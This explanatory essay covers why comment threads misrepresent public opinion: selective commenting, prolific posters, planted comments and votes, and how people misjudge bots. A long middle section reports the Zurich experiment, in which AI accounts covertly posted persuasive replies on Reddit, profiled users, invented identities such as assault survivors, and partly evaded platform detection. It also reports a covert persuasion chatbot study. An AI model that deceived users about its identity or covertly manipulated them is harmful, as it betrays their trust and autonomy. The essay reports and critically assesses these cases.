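A reader can't infer a town's opinion from a comment thread without knowing how much more likely opponents are to comment than supporters. If 36 of the 40 comments are hostile, the town could be 90 per cent opposed, with both sides equally likely to comment. It could also be 60 per cent opposed if opponents are 6 times as likely to comment, or 20 per cent opposed if they are 36 times as likely.

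Measuring k requires some information about the people who read without commenting. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, came close to this with Facebook advertisements about racial justice, designed with the American campaign group Color of Change. The advertisements reached about 135,000 people. In areas where less than 30 per cent of the 2020 vote was Republican, about 55 per cent of the comments expressed conservative views. If the Republican vote share matches the share of readers who disagreed with the advertisements, opponents there commented at nearly three times the rate of everyone else, or more. The vote share is only a rough guide, partly because Facebook showed the advertisements to the people it expected to respond.

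The reactions to the same posts made them look like a great success, while the comments made them look unpopular. In those areas about 10 per cent of the people the posts reached clicked a reaction, nearly always a supportive one such as "like" or "love", while 0.8 per cent wrote a comment. Even in areas that voted more than 70 per cent Republican, about 7 per cent clicked a supportive reaction and only 0.3 per cent wrote a supportive comment. The reactions aren't a survey either, since a "like" takes a second and Facebook's menu has no plain "dislike".

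### A few people write most of it

Commenters also differ in how often they post. In the example above, if each of the ten opponents posts twice and the other eight commenters post once, the opponents make up 56 per cent of the commenters but write 71 per cent of the comments.

*Disproportionate Voices* (Kim and Noh, 2025) examined 260 million comments that 6.2 million users posted between 2008 and 2020 on Naver News, South Korea's largest news platform. The most active 10 per cent of commenters wrote 50 per cent of the comments, while the least active 50 per cent wrote 15 per cent, so the first group wrote about 17 times as much per person on average. The top 1 per cent wrote 24 to 31 times as much per person as the average commenter, depending on the kind of news. These figures exclude readers who never commented. The imbalance was greatest in political news and under the most popular stories,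 and it grew in the weeks before presidential elections, when people are most likely to look for signs of public opinion.

The heaviest commenters were also the rudest. Kim and Noh used software to classify a sample of comments. It rated 61 per cent of those by the least active commenters as civil and 6 per cent as hateful, meaning that they attacked a social group. For the most active 1 per cent of commenters, the figures were 40 and 15 per cent. The gap was particularly wide in politics. This doesn't show that commenting makes people hostile, because angry people may comment more.

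Bots do not seem to explain the imbalance. Kim and Noh looked for accounts that kept posting the same or similar text, and found too few to affect the results. A careful bot operator would escape that check, but people with strong opinions and free time can produce the pattern without bots.

A reader can partly correct for prolific commenters by counting names instead of comments, but this doesn't explain why those people commented and others didn't.

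### What rises to the top

Few people read a long thread to the end, so the order of the comments matters, as does the platform's choice of which posts to promote. Platforms often base both on how much response something gets, and disagreement tends to attract it. In a second experiment, Donati and Song showed one of the advertisements to about a million Facebook users. Some saw it with no comments, and others with two supportive comments, two opposing ones or one of each. Real users had written all the comments during the first campaign, and software hid any new ones.

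Opposing comments raised the number of reactions, comments and shares by about 43 per cent and link clicks by 15 per cent, compared with no comments. Supportive comments had little effect. A platform that promotes whatever people respond to would therefore tend to promote posts with opposing comments. The 43 per cent rise was small in absolute terms, though, because only about 2 in every 10,000 people reacted, commented or shared at all.

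In this experiment, contradicting the post was enough for ranking to reward a comment, although ranking is often said to reward anger. The opposing comments were no more toxic than the supportive ones on an automated measure. In a survey version of the experiment, however, opposing comments left Democrats much angrier and more annoyed than supportive ones did.

Readers on Naver can vote comments up or down, and *Cross-National Information Attacks* (2026) describes how sorting by these votes raises comments that attract broad agreement and lowers divisive ones. But voters, like commenters, choose whether to take part, so their agreement doesn't show that readers in general agree. The top few comments also get far more attention than the rest, which makes those positions a good target for anyone trying to manipulate the discussion.

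### How many people readers imagine

Most readers don't allow for all this because they don't expect it. When Donati and Song asked people who had seen the progressive posts without comments, about 48 per cent said progressives would be more likely to comment on them and 17 per cent said conservatives would.

*Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) reports three surveys of 1,090 Americans. On average, participants guessed that a little over 40 per cent of active Reddit accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment over 18 months. The true figure, from an earlier study of the platform, was 3.1 per cent. Participants also guessed that 47 per cent of Facebook users had shared false news, when the figure was 8.5 per cent.

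Participants were much better at guessing volume. The accounts that had posted something toxic wrote 33 per cent of everything on Reddit, and participants estimated about 38 per cent. Lee and colleagues conclude that people notice roughly the right amount of material from these accounts but greatly overestimate how many authors wrote it.

The size of the error depends on what counts as toxic. The 3.1 per cent figure includes only accounts with a comment that, according to Google's software, nine people in ten would find severely toxic. If five in ten is enough, the true share rises to 33 per cent and the average guess is only 8 percentage points too high. To test whether participants had misunderstood the strict definition, Lee and colleagues showed them 20 real comments and asked which ones the software had flagged. Participants were good at this, but still guessed that 45 per cent of accounts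 had posted such comments. So a misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the error, although the headline comparison uses the threshold that makes the error look largest.

The 33 per cent includes everything those accounts wrote, most of which may have been harmless. Accounts that post more are also more likely to post at least one toxic comment. If every comment had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being toxic, about 1 per cent of accounts with ten comments would have posted a toxic one, compared with 63 per cent of accounts with a thousand comments.

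In the third survey, participants who learned the true figures felt better and saw less moral decline in the country than participants who read about Reddit's history. They also had a more accurate idea of how little other Americans want harmful content to spread. Their general cynicism and their trust in human nature did not change.

The conclusions readers draw from comments can affect their own opinions. In *Science by social media* (2019), Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues showed people blog posts that either supported or disputed the scientific consensus on climate change, and separately varied whether the comments supported or disputed it. The comments changed how far participants thought other readers agreed, which in turn changed participants' own views on climate change. Earlier research, reviewed in *Ideological differences in engagement in public debate on Twitter* (2020), found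 that comments on news articles influence people's perceptions of public opinion more than counts of likes and dislikes do.

### Planted comments and planted votes

Anyone who wants to make an opinion look popular can take advantage of this habit. In *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2020) tested how pro-Russian comments of the kind used in astroturfing affected 2,353 people. According to EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project that tracks pro-Kremlin disinformation and whose material the researchers drew on, they invented Facebook previews of news stories from a reliable outlet. The stories were about the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal, the 2016 US election and the use of poison gas in Syria. Each preview had two comments below it that cast doubt on whether Russia, or in the last case the Syrian government, was responsible.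 The comments changed participants' opinions and made them less certain.

*Forged Examples as Disinformation* (Zerback and Töpfl, 2021) used the same three issues to study what readers thought the public believed. According to the University of Passau, the experiment found that even a few forged comments could bias readers' estimates of public opinion in the intended direction.

The researchers also tried to protect readers before they saw the comments. A general warning or a rebuttal of arguments that the comments didn't use did little. Rebutting the arguments that the comments did use worked, but the protection was gone two weeks later. This doesn't show how long the comments themselves influenced readers.

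Even two comments can reasonably change a reader's estimate of public opinion if the reader takes them for a random sample. If both comments expressed the same view, such a reader, starting with no idea what the public thought, would be right to raise their estimate of the share who held that view from 50 to 75 per cent. The mistake is to treat commenters as a random sample, and readers can make it just as easily when the comments are honest.

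Donati and Song surveyed 3,868 people, showing them three posts with either two real comments under each or none. Opposing comments moved attitudes away from the posts by 0.12 standard deviations, a small shift. The share of participants who promised a donation to Color of Change fell by about 5 percentage points, from 73 per cent. Only Democrats changed their estimates of what other people thought, so the comments must also have influenced people in some other way.

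Votes are easier to fake than comments. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested how a planted vote affects a comment's later ratings. Over five months, they randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments on an unnamed news site that, according to MIT News, worked much like Reddit. Because the changes were random, any later difference in ratings came from the planted vote and not from the quality of the comment.

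*Social influence bias*, the Living Library's digest of the paper, reports that a planted positive vote made further positive votes 32 per cent more likely, and that this advantage built up until final ratings were 25 per cent higher on average. *The Problem With Online Ratings* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2014) reports that boosted comments were also 30 per cent more likely than untouched ones to reach a score of 10. Planted negative votes didn't have the opposite effect, because other users corrected them.

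So the effect of a single vote can last as long as the comment's rating does. Some of the people who voted for a comment with a score of 40 did so because others had, so the score doesn't represent 40 independent opinions. A sincere first vote, such as one from the commenter's sister, can have the same effect as a planted one. The strength of the effect varied by topic, and users of that site already tended to vote up more than down, so the 25 per cent figure may not apply elsewhere.

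### When covert influence is weak

Experiments like Zerback's show people forged comments, but in ordinary life covert messages often reach hardly anyone. Knowledge at Wharton's *What public discourse gets wrong about social media misinformation* cites Facebook's 2017 announcement that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans. These posts made up about 0.004 per cent of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

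The best test of covert persuasion over time is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), for which Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It raised the subject only when the conversation offered a natural opening. Other participants had an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of these then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against their view.

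Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument would shift the result by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation would shift it by about 21.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of its conversations with the participants it was trying to persuade, and 40 per cent of those participants never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Passing remarks in a chat about something else were also much weaker than a sustained argument. They moved the participants who saw them by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

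Chatbots can still be persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI systems more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters across nearly 19,000 conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, contrasts such results with the lack of evidence that AI is persuading people in the real world. The experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that both could be true because most people don't regularly discuss policy with a chatbot instructed to change their minds.

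In Donati and Song's Facebook experiment, only about 0.3 per cent of users expanded the advertisement, which is how they could see the comments. A planted comment can't affect people who never open the thread, so a survey that shows comments to every participant will overstate how much a campaign can affect the public as a whole. Such a survey is a better guide to how comments affect the people who read them.

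In other ways a chatbot is a poor substitute for a comment section. Its subject has to come up in conversation, whereas a comment about the high street appears under an article about the high street. A chatbot is also a single voice in a private conversation, while a thread seems to show what many people think. Velez and colleagues measured participants' own views on basic income but didn't ask how popular participants thought the policy was. Forged comments biased that kind of belief in Zerback and Töpfl's experiment, so the chatbot result is not evidence that planted comments don't affect readers' ideas of public opinion. However, none of the comment experiments followed readers through weeks of ordinary life, in which polls and neighbours also influence what people think the public believes.

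### One-sided without being fake

A reader is right not to infer the town's opinion from the forty comments. The thread shows that some people object and why, but not how likely their opponents were to comment. A random survey of 100 residents would usually come within about 10 points of the truth, while 4,000 comments might be off by 40 points.

The comments can't show what silent readers think of the closure. Those readers might oppose it too, or not care, so it would also be a mistake to conclude that a silent majority supports it.

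It would also be a mistake to conclude that the commenters are fake. Unanimous comments about shop takings pointed to a single operator only because honest people often disagreed about the takings. Honest people who comment because they are annoyed disagree much less. If the town is evenly split and opponents are ten times as likely to comment, about one in seven threads of twenty honest comments will be entirely hostile.

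Even a commenter who claims that nobody in the town wants the closure may be sincere. *Ideological differences in engagement in public debate on Twitter* describes the false consensus effect, in which people think their own opinion is more common than it is. A resident whose friends all hate the plan, and who then reads thirty-nine comments that mostly agree with them, could easily believe that the whole town hates it.

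## Telling fake accounts from people who disagree

Honest threads can be one-sided, but a reader may still wonder which of the forty commenters are fake. Anyone who tries to pick them out will miss some fakes and suspect some real people. Which mistake is more common depends on the reader's skill and on the base rate, the proportion of commenters who are fake.

Suppose a reader suspects 80 per cent of the bots they meet and 20 per cent of the humans. If 5 per cent of 1,000 accounts are bots, the reader suspects 40 bots and 190 humans, so only 17 per cent of the suspicions are right. If 25 per cent are bots, the reader suspects 200 bots and 150 humans, so 57 per cent of the suspicions are right.

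The table shows how often a suspicion is right for this reader and two others. The cautious reader misses half the bots but rarely suspects a human. The poor reader spots bots about as well as most people spot liars.

| Share of accounts that are bots | Suspects 80% of bots, 20% of humans | Cautious: 50% of bots, 2% of humans | Poor: 54% of bots, 46% of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8% | 5% | 0.2% |
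| 1% | 4% | 20% | 1% |
| 5% | 17% | 57% | 6% |
| 25% | 57% | 89% | 28% |
| 50% | 80% | 96% | 54% |

If two of forty commenters are bots, a reader who spots 80 per cent of bots but wrongly suspects 20 per cent of humans will suspect about nine commenters, seven or eight of whom will be real people. This reader classifies 80 per cent of accounts correctly, whereas someone who never suspected anybody would get 95 per cent right. When bots are rare, wrongly suspecting fewer people improves the accuracy of accusations more than catching every bot does.

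Suspicion from a reader who flags 80 per cent of bots and 20 per cent of real people is still evidence. Its likelihood ratio of 4 raises the chance that an account is a bot from 5 to 17 per cent, which is enough to justify checking the account's history.

### How well people spot fakes

Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz (2023), in *Political bot bias in the perception of online discourse*, showed 498 Americans sixteen political tweets. Eight came from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose accounts posed as Americans, and eight came from ordinary users on the same dates. Participants rated each tweet from 1 (definitely a human) to 7 (definitely a bot). The Russian tweets averaged 4.3 and the ordinary ones 3.3, so people noticed something, but both averages were close to the midpoint of the scale. (The researchers call the Russian accounts bots, although the agency's staff wrote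 many of its posts by hand.)

Most of these tweets were written years before chatbots could hold a conversation. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found in six experiments that 4,600 participants could not tell AI-written profiles for dating, job and home-rental sites from human ones. Participants took contractions, the word "I" and mentions of family as signs of a human author, but a language model can easily produce all three. In a 2024 experiment by Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner, people discussed politics online with both humans and AI bots. They knew both were present but identified the other users correctly only 42 per cent of the time.

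In other experiments, people were more averse to mistaking a bot for a human than a human for a bot. This makes sense if missing a bot does more harm than insulting a person. But where bots are rare, it pushes readers towards mistaking humans for bots, which the table shows to be the most common error.

### The Zurich experiment

In November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich began posting AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, without telling anyone there. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view at all.

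*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, describes how software discarded posts that required knowledge of recent events and assigned the rest at random to three treatments. In the generic treatment, language models saw only the post. In the personalised treatment, they also received a guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The "community aligned" treatment used a model the team had trained on comments that had won deltas.

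For each post, the system wrote sixteen replies, and a language model compared them in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes so that the reply would not seem suspiciously fast. The team says a researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

Over four months the accounts commented on 1,061 posts, of which the team analysed the 478 that nobody later deleted. Personalised comments received deltas on 18 per cent of posts, generic ones on 17 per cent and community-aligned ones on 9 per cent. The human rate was about 3 per cent. The margins of error for the personalised and generic comments overlap almost completely, so the profiling made little difference, if any.

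The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a total of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7 per cent. This cruder figure is still more than twice the human rate. But neither comparison shows that the software argued better than people do, because the team posted the best of sixteen attempts, while the human rate covers every top-level comment, including hasty ones.

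The AI accounts also lied about themselves. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) found that the accounts adopted an identity in 43 per cent of the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released, and appealed to first-hand experience in about 65 per cent. One account claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault, another claimed to have been a surrogate mother, and a third wrote as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The delta rates therefore can't separate the effect of good arguments from that of false testimony, and a person who invented a suitable past for every argument might also exceed 3 per cent.

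### What the users noticed

According to *Can AI Change Your View?*, users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. This is the researchers' own account, and silence is weak evidence that nobody had doubts. Under the forum's rules, members may not accuse each other of arguing in bad faith, so a suspicious member might have said nothing or written privately to the moderators.

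The comments were also very rare. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that the accounts posted about 10 to 15 times a day, when the whole forum averaged 7,000 posts. That is about 0.2 per cent, the top row of the table. If there had been no other bots, the 80/20 reader would have wrongly suspected about 125 human comments for each Zurich comment they caught. Members who took each other for human were nearly always right, even while the experiment was running. (Nobody knows how many other people were posting AI text there without saying so.)

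Reddit's own systems did better than its users at spotting the fake accounts. Ho reports that the team started with 34 accounts and that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their posts without telling them. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that Reddit had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward. But thirteen accounts kept going, and the team's accounts built up more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation. Their good record on the forum was part of the deception, although such a record is usually a reason to trust a stranger.

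Jaidka and Ahmed compared the AI accounts' comments with human ones from the same forum. The AI comments were more adversarial, appealed to authority more often, and relied more on outside sources relative to personal experience. These differences are useful to someone with 1,500 comments to analyse, but much less useful for judging one comment, because a well-informed person who disagrees with a post will also contradict it and cite a source. A reader who treated those habits as signs of a bot would suspect some of the forum's best contributors.

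### The ethical dispute

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after they had finished collecting data, and the moderators told the forum in late April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the experiment was morally and legally wrong and threatened legal action, and the company banned the accounts.

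The researchers admitted they had broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. Ho quotes their argument that consent-based studies can't show how people behave when they don't know someone is trying to persuade them. People in such studies know that researchers are watching, and many are paid to take part. The team also said the university's ethics committee had approved their study.

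The university described the committee's role differently. It said the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and given the team non-binding advice to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher, but judged the risks minimal and saw no reason to suppress the findings. The researchers then apologised and decided not to publish.

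Critics also objected to particular choices. The Decoder reports that the team falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent. The moderators said the team had moved to personalised arguments without a further ethics review. One account argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a researcher had checked every comment for harm. Dominika Blonski, the data protection commissioner for the canton of Zurich, told Swissinfo of concerns that the profiling might have broken the law.

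The researchers were right that they couldn't warn each user in advance and still find out whether anyone would notice. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, which harmed nobody but couldn't answer that question. But secrecy doesn't explain why the accounts posed as rape survivors, or why the team didn't approach the moderators. The moderators told Retraction Watch they had often helped researchers who asked first. They also said they would have refused this study, but expecting a refusal would have been a poor reason not to ask.

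Sarah Gilbert, research director at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether, after the experiment, people on the forum would still trust that they were talking to humans, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Some readers had already lost that trust. One commenter on Retraction Watch's report wrote that Reddit was "basically 95% bots at this point", replying to someone who belonged to a small Reddit group about a fifteen-year-old video game and knew many of its members well.

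### Suspecting the other side

Several experiments have tested whether people are more likely to judge their political opponents to be bots. In *Disagree?*, Wischnewski and colleagues (2021) asked 151 participants to judge whether 24 Twitter accounts belonged to humans or bots. The researchers expected participants to rate accounts they disagreed with as more bot-like, but only those more familiar with Twitter did. In that group, the effect did not depend on whether the account was clearly human, clearly a bot or hard to classify.

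An effect that appears in only one subgroup of a small sample is weak evidence, because researchers who compare enough subgroups will find some differences by chance. The university's press release, *Dealing with Software Robots* (Vierjahn, 2021), left out this limitation and described a general tendency across three surveys with about 600 participants. Although all the participants were from the United States, it quoted Magdalena Wischnewski as saying that the results applied to other countries and to all areas of life where people disagree.

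Later work suggests that the bias exists but differs by party. In *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Partisan Political Bots* (2020), Yan, Yang and colleagues asked 656 participants to tell bots from humans on Twitter. Conservative profiles caused more confusion than liberal ones, and Republicans made more mistakes overall. Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for humans, while Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative humans for bots.

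Schweitzer and colleagues ran four studies, each with about 500 Americans. In one, participants read liberal and conservative replies to the same tweets and rated how bot-like they seemed on the seven-point scale. Republicans gave the liberal replies an average of 3.7, compared with 3.2 from Democrats. Democrats gave the conservative replies 4.4, compared with 3.8 from Republicans. But Republicans rated the two kinds of reply about equally, so only Democrats saw the other side's replies as clearly more bot-like than their own side's.

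In the study with Russian tweets, whether a tweet was Russian or ordinary changed its average rating by about 1 point, while the reader's party changed it by about 0.3. This partisan bias was equally strong for both kinds of tweet. So participants responded more to the tweet itself than to their own politics, at least in a test where the researchers had chosen human accounts that a bot detector rated as very human.

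In another of the studies, participants estimated how likely it was that bots had written tweets disputing the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats gave an average of 59 to tweets that supported Donald Trump after the 2020 election, and Republicans gave 43. The two groups' estimates did not reliably differ for tweets that supported Hillary Clinton after 2016.

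Some of this suspicion could be reasonable. Schweitzer and colleagues note that political bots have mostly promoted conservative causes, so anyone who knows this should be slightly more suspicious of a conservative tweet. Republican readers who know it should be too. When two groups rate the same tweet differently, they either started with different beliefs about who uses bots or judged the tweet by whether they liked it, and these experiments can't fully separate these explanations.

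In *Not our kind of crowd!*, Lüders and colleagues (2025) surveyed 452 Twitter users and found that people tended to associate the dangers of bots with their political opponents rather than see them as a threat to everyone. In an experiment with 619 participants, political leanings explained systematic errors in telling bots from humans. Participants also said they wanted to avoid bots, but someone who looks for bots only among opponents may unknowingly interact with those on their own side.

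Even a moderate bias makes suspicions of opponents less reliable than suspicions of allies. Suppose that 5 per cent of the accounts on each side are bots and that a reader spots 80 per cent of them, but also wrongly suspects 30 per cent of human opponents and 10 per cent of human allies. About 30 per cent of the reader's suspicions of allies will then be correct, compared with about 12 per cent of their suspicions of opponents.

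### Why an opponent might seem fake

Psychologists have described two habits of mind that could produce this bias. One is naive realism, the belief that one sees the world as it is, a term associated with Lee Ross and Andrew Ward. People who think this way expect anyone reasonable with the same information to agree with them, so they attribute disagreement to ignorance, irrationality or bias. A resident who thinks the high street closure is obviously a disaster may find it hard to believe that a real neighbour supports it, and may decide that a bot wrote the supportive comment.

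Naive cynicism is the tendency to expect other people to be more self-serving than they are. In 1999, Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich found that spouses expected their partners to claim too much credit for the good things in the marriage and accept too little blame for the bad. In fact, spouses tended to claim too much of both the credit and the blame. Online, the same habit would lead readers to assume that a commenter who praises the closure works for the council.

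Naive realism is consistent with Wischnewski and colleagues' finding that people saw accounts they agreed with as more credible and therefore less like bots. But the experiments on bots weren't designed to tell these explanations apart, or to separate them from simple dislike.

Beliefs about bots in general may add to the problem. In experiments published in 2023, participants overestimated how common bots were and thought other people were more easily fooled by them than they were themselves. After participants had seen some bots, both tendencies grew stronger, and participants became less sure that they could recognise bots. So practice with fakes can make readers more suspicious without making them more accurate. By the arithmetic at the start of this section, a reader who thinks 25 per cent of accounts are bots, when the true figure is 5 per cent, will expect most of their suspicions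 to be right even though five in six are wrong.

### Nine million accusations

People may behave differently in an argument than in an experiment. For *You are a Bot!*, Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner collected English-language replies on Twitter that contained the word "bot", from 2007 to the end of 2022. They trained a language model to recognise accusations and found about 9 million.

The meaning of the accusation changed around 2017. Until then, people mostly used the word for accounts that behaved mechanically, such as by sending the same greeting every morning or answering customer complaints with a stock reply. The words used in the most similar contexts were terms like "software" and "script". From 2017 they were "troll", "idiot" and "moron", along with "paid", "shill" and "russian". The first three fit naive realism and the others fit naive cynicism, although a list of words can't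 show what anyone was thinking. Accusations also became much more toxic, while ordinary replies on Twitter did not.

By 2021, thirteen of the twenty largest groups of tweets that drew accusations were about politics. In a sample of 1,540 exchanges between Americans, most accusations came from left-leaning users and targeted right-leaning ones. Left-leaning users also accused each other fairly often, while right-leaning users rarely did.

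Assenmacher and colleagues used Botometer, the scoring tool described earlier, to check whether 13,638 accounts that at least two people had directly called bots really were bots. If accusers were good judges, accounts with more accusers should have had higher scores. The rank correlation between the number of accusers and the score, which is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when the two rankings match exactly, was 0.23 before 2017 and only 0.08 afterwards.

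These figures may understate how well accusers did. Botometer could only score accounts that still existed when the researchers collected their data. If Twitter had already removed some of the accused accounts for being bots, the figures leave out those correct accusations.

### A million private checks

Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, studied people who had doubts about a Twitter account and looked it up on Botometer, a public website that scored accounts from 0 to 1. He used the site's records from September 2020 to June 2023. Removing bulk requests from researchers and software left almost 1.2 million checks of 834,749 accounts.

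The accounts people checked didn't fit the stereotype of a bot. The typical one was almost four years old, about twice as old as the typical Twitter account, and had four times as many followers. Names ending in a long string of digits, which many users regard as a sign of a bot, were hardly more common among them than among other accounts. People mostly checked accounts that posted about politics, cryptocurrency or things for sale. They rarely checked K-pop fans, who post repetitively, in large numbers and under invented names.

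Most of these checks were inconclusive. The median score was 0.35, and only 16.5 per cent of accounts scored 0.8 or more, the range that users of the tool conventionally read as bot-like. But Elmas also identified 801 accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day. Their median score was 0.63, and by August 2026 the platform had suspended 22.3 per cent of them, compared with an estimated 12.9 per cent of all checked accounts. The difference in suspension rates remained after Elmas controlled for score, follower numbers, political content and the period of the check.

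Elmas also sorted these bursts of checking by what the account was doing that day. Accounts that were mostly replying to people, often in long arguments, had the lowest median score, 0.48. He suggests that when a crowd checks a combative opponent, the opponent is usually human. The figure alone is weak support for this, since it comes from 91 bursts and is above the 0.35 median for all checked accounts. Better support comes from checked accounts in general, where replies made up 41 per cent of posts by the lowest-scoring accounts and 2 per cent of posts by the highest-scoring.

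### How both studies can be right

The two studies' findings seem to conflict on whether public suspicion helps identify bots, partly because the studies recorded different behaviour. People say "you're a bot" to opponents in front of an audience, and it works as an insult whether or not they believe it. Someone who looks up an account privately can't humiliate its owner that way, so they are more likely to want to know the answer. Their motives still vary. The most checked account was Elon Musk's, which 217 people looked up on one day in August 2022, during his legal dispute with Twitter over bots.

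Private checks are also more independent than accusations in a thread, where people can copy one another. People who check an account privately can't see each other's searches, though a viral post may send them all to the same place.

The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. Across all the accounts in Elmas's data, the rank correlation between the number of checks and the bot score was only 0.05, slightly below the 0.08 for public accusations after 2017. It was bound to be low because 85 per cent of the accounts had exactly one check. The signal comes from the roughly one in a thousand checked accounts that several people checked. A single check, like a single accusation, is very weak evidence of whether an account is a bot.

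Even for that group, the signal is moderate. More than three-quarters of the 801 accounts had not been suspended three years later. Platforms also suspend accounts for abuse and other offences unrelated to automation, and people suspicious enough to check an account may also report it. Small numbers of people checked 212 of the accounts, over a quarter of the group, within a few days in January 2023, and most of those accounts had machine-generated names. That looks like an organised hunt for spam rather than people wondering about a stranger in an argument.

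Both studies depend on Botometer, so the criticisms of that tool reported earlier apply to them too. Botometer was trained on accounts that people had labelled as bots or humans, so its scores may agree with public suspicion because both share the same mistakes. Its scores also can't confirm that an account is fake if a person runs it by hand. Elmas works at the Indiana University observatory that runs the tool, but he doesn't treat its scores as proof, and the suspension figures give him a second, independent measure.

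Newer bots may make replies a less reliable sign that an account is human. The Zurich accounts spent four months replying to people and arguing with them, the behaviour that looked most human in Elmas's data.

### People mistaken for machines

Nobody knows how many of those accused of being bots are human, but the number must be large. *You are a Bot!* counted 171,215 accounts that someone had explicitly called bots. 983 different people accused one account a total of 1,321 times. Of the accounts that the researchers could score on a scale from human to bot, more fell at the human end than at the bot end.

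People treat what someone writes differently when they take the writer for a bot. In the last of Schweitzer and colleagues' studies, 500 participants read a tweet praising a politician from the other party. Some learned that a human had posted it and others that a bot had. On seven-point scales, the tweet scored 3.0 for trust in the human group and 1.7 in the bot group. For how seriously it deserved to be taken, it scored 3.5 and 2.1. The comparison isn't quite fair, because participants in the bot group also saw a screen of identical tweets posted at once. That is itself a good reason for distrust, and one that people wrongly called bots usually haven't given.

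It is less clear whether accusations drive people away. Elmas found that 17.1 per cent of accounts disappeared from a sample of Twitter posts after someone had checked them, compared with 14.3 per cent of similar accounts that nobody had yet checked. But the owners couldn't see the checks, so the checks can't have discouraged them. Some of those owners may also have faced public accusations, which the data don't record.

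A person accused of being a bot has little evidence to offer in reply. Botometer's website let visitors say whether they thought an account was a bot and explain why. Of 5,710 responses, 3,528 said that the account was human, and 88 per cent of the explanations for that answer were that the account belonged to the visitor or to someone they knew. Explanations for calling an account a bot cited evidence that others could check, such as how often it posted or whether it acted together with other accounts. "I'm human" may be true, but a bot can post it too. In Assenmacher and colleagues' data, one of the early tweets that drew accusations consisted of "i'm a human" three times over.

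Suspicion of AI writing also falls more heavily on people writing in a second language. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers, and the detectors wrongly classed an average of about 61 per cent as AI-written. The best current detectors make far fewer mistakes, but a human reader who takes plain, careful English for a chatbot's may still make the same error. In the high street example, that reader might dismiss the comment by the resident who asked a chatbot to correct her grammar, or one by a resident who corrected her own with a dictionary.

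Proof of authorship doesn't always help. In December 2022 the moderators of r/Art, a large Reddit forum, banned the illustrator Ben Moran over a digital painting they took to be AI-generated. Moran offered to show them the working files. A moderator answered that the painting looked so much like AI that it made no difference whether Moran had painted it, and advised Moran to find another style.

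## Doubting true claims along with false ones

Someone who has just read a warning about fake comments will probably believe fewer comments. Some of the comments they now reject will be false and others true. The warning may have taught them to tell the two apart, or only made them harder to convince.

### Skill and suspicion

Signal detection theory separates these two effects. It grew out of work on radar, where someone had to decide whether a faint signal was an aircraft or noise. The John Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image* traces it to a paper on pulsed radar and describes how it was later applied to vision and medical diagnosis. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues were the first to apply it to fake news.

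The theory assumes that each claim strikes the reader as more or less plausible. True claims seem more plausible on average, but some sound absurd, and some false claims sound sensible. The reader sets a threshold of plausibility and accepts every claim above it. Accepting a true claim is a hit, and accepting a false one is a false alarm. A stricter threshold reduces both hits and false alarms.

Discernment, which psychologists also call discrimination or sensitivity, is the distance between the average plausibility of true claims and that of false ones. If each group follows a bell curve of the same width, the distance is:

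d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A reader with a d′ of 0 can't tell true claims from false ones. Response bias is separate and depends on where the reader sets the threshold.

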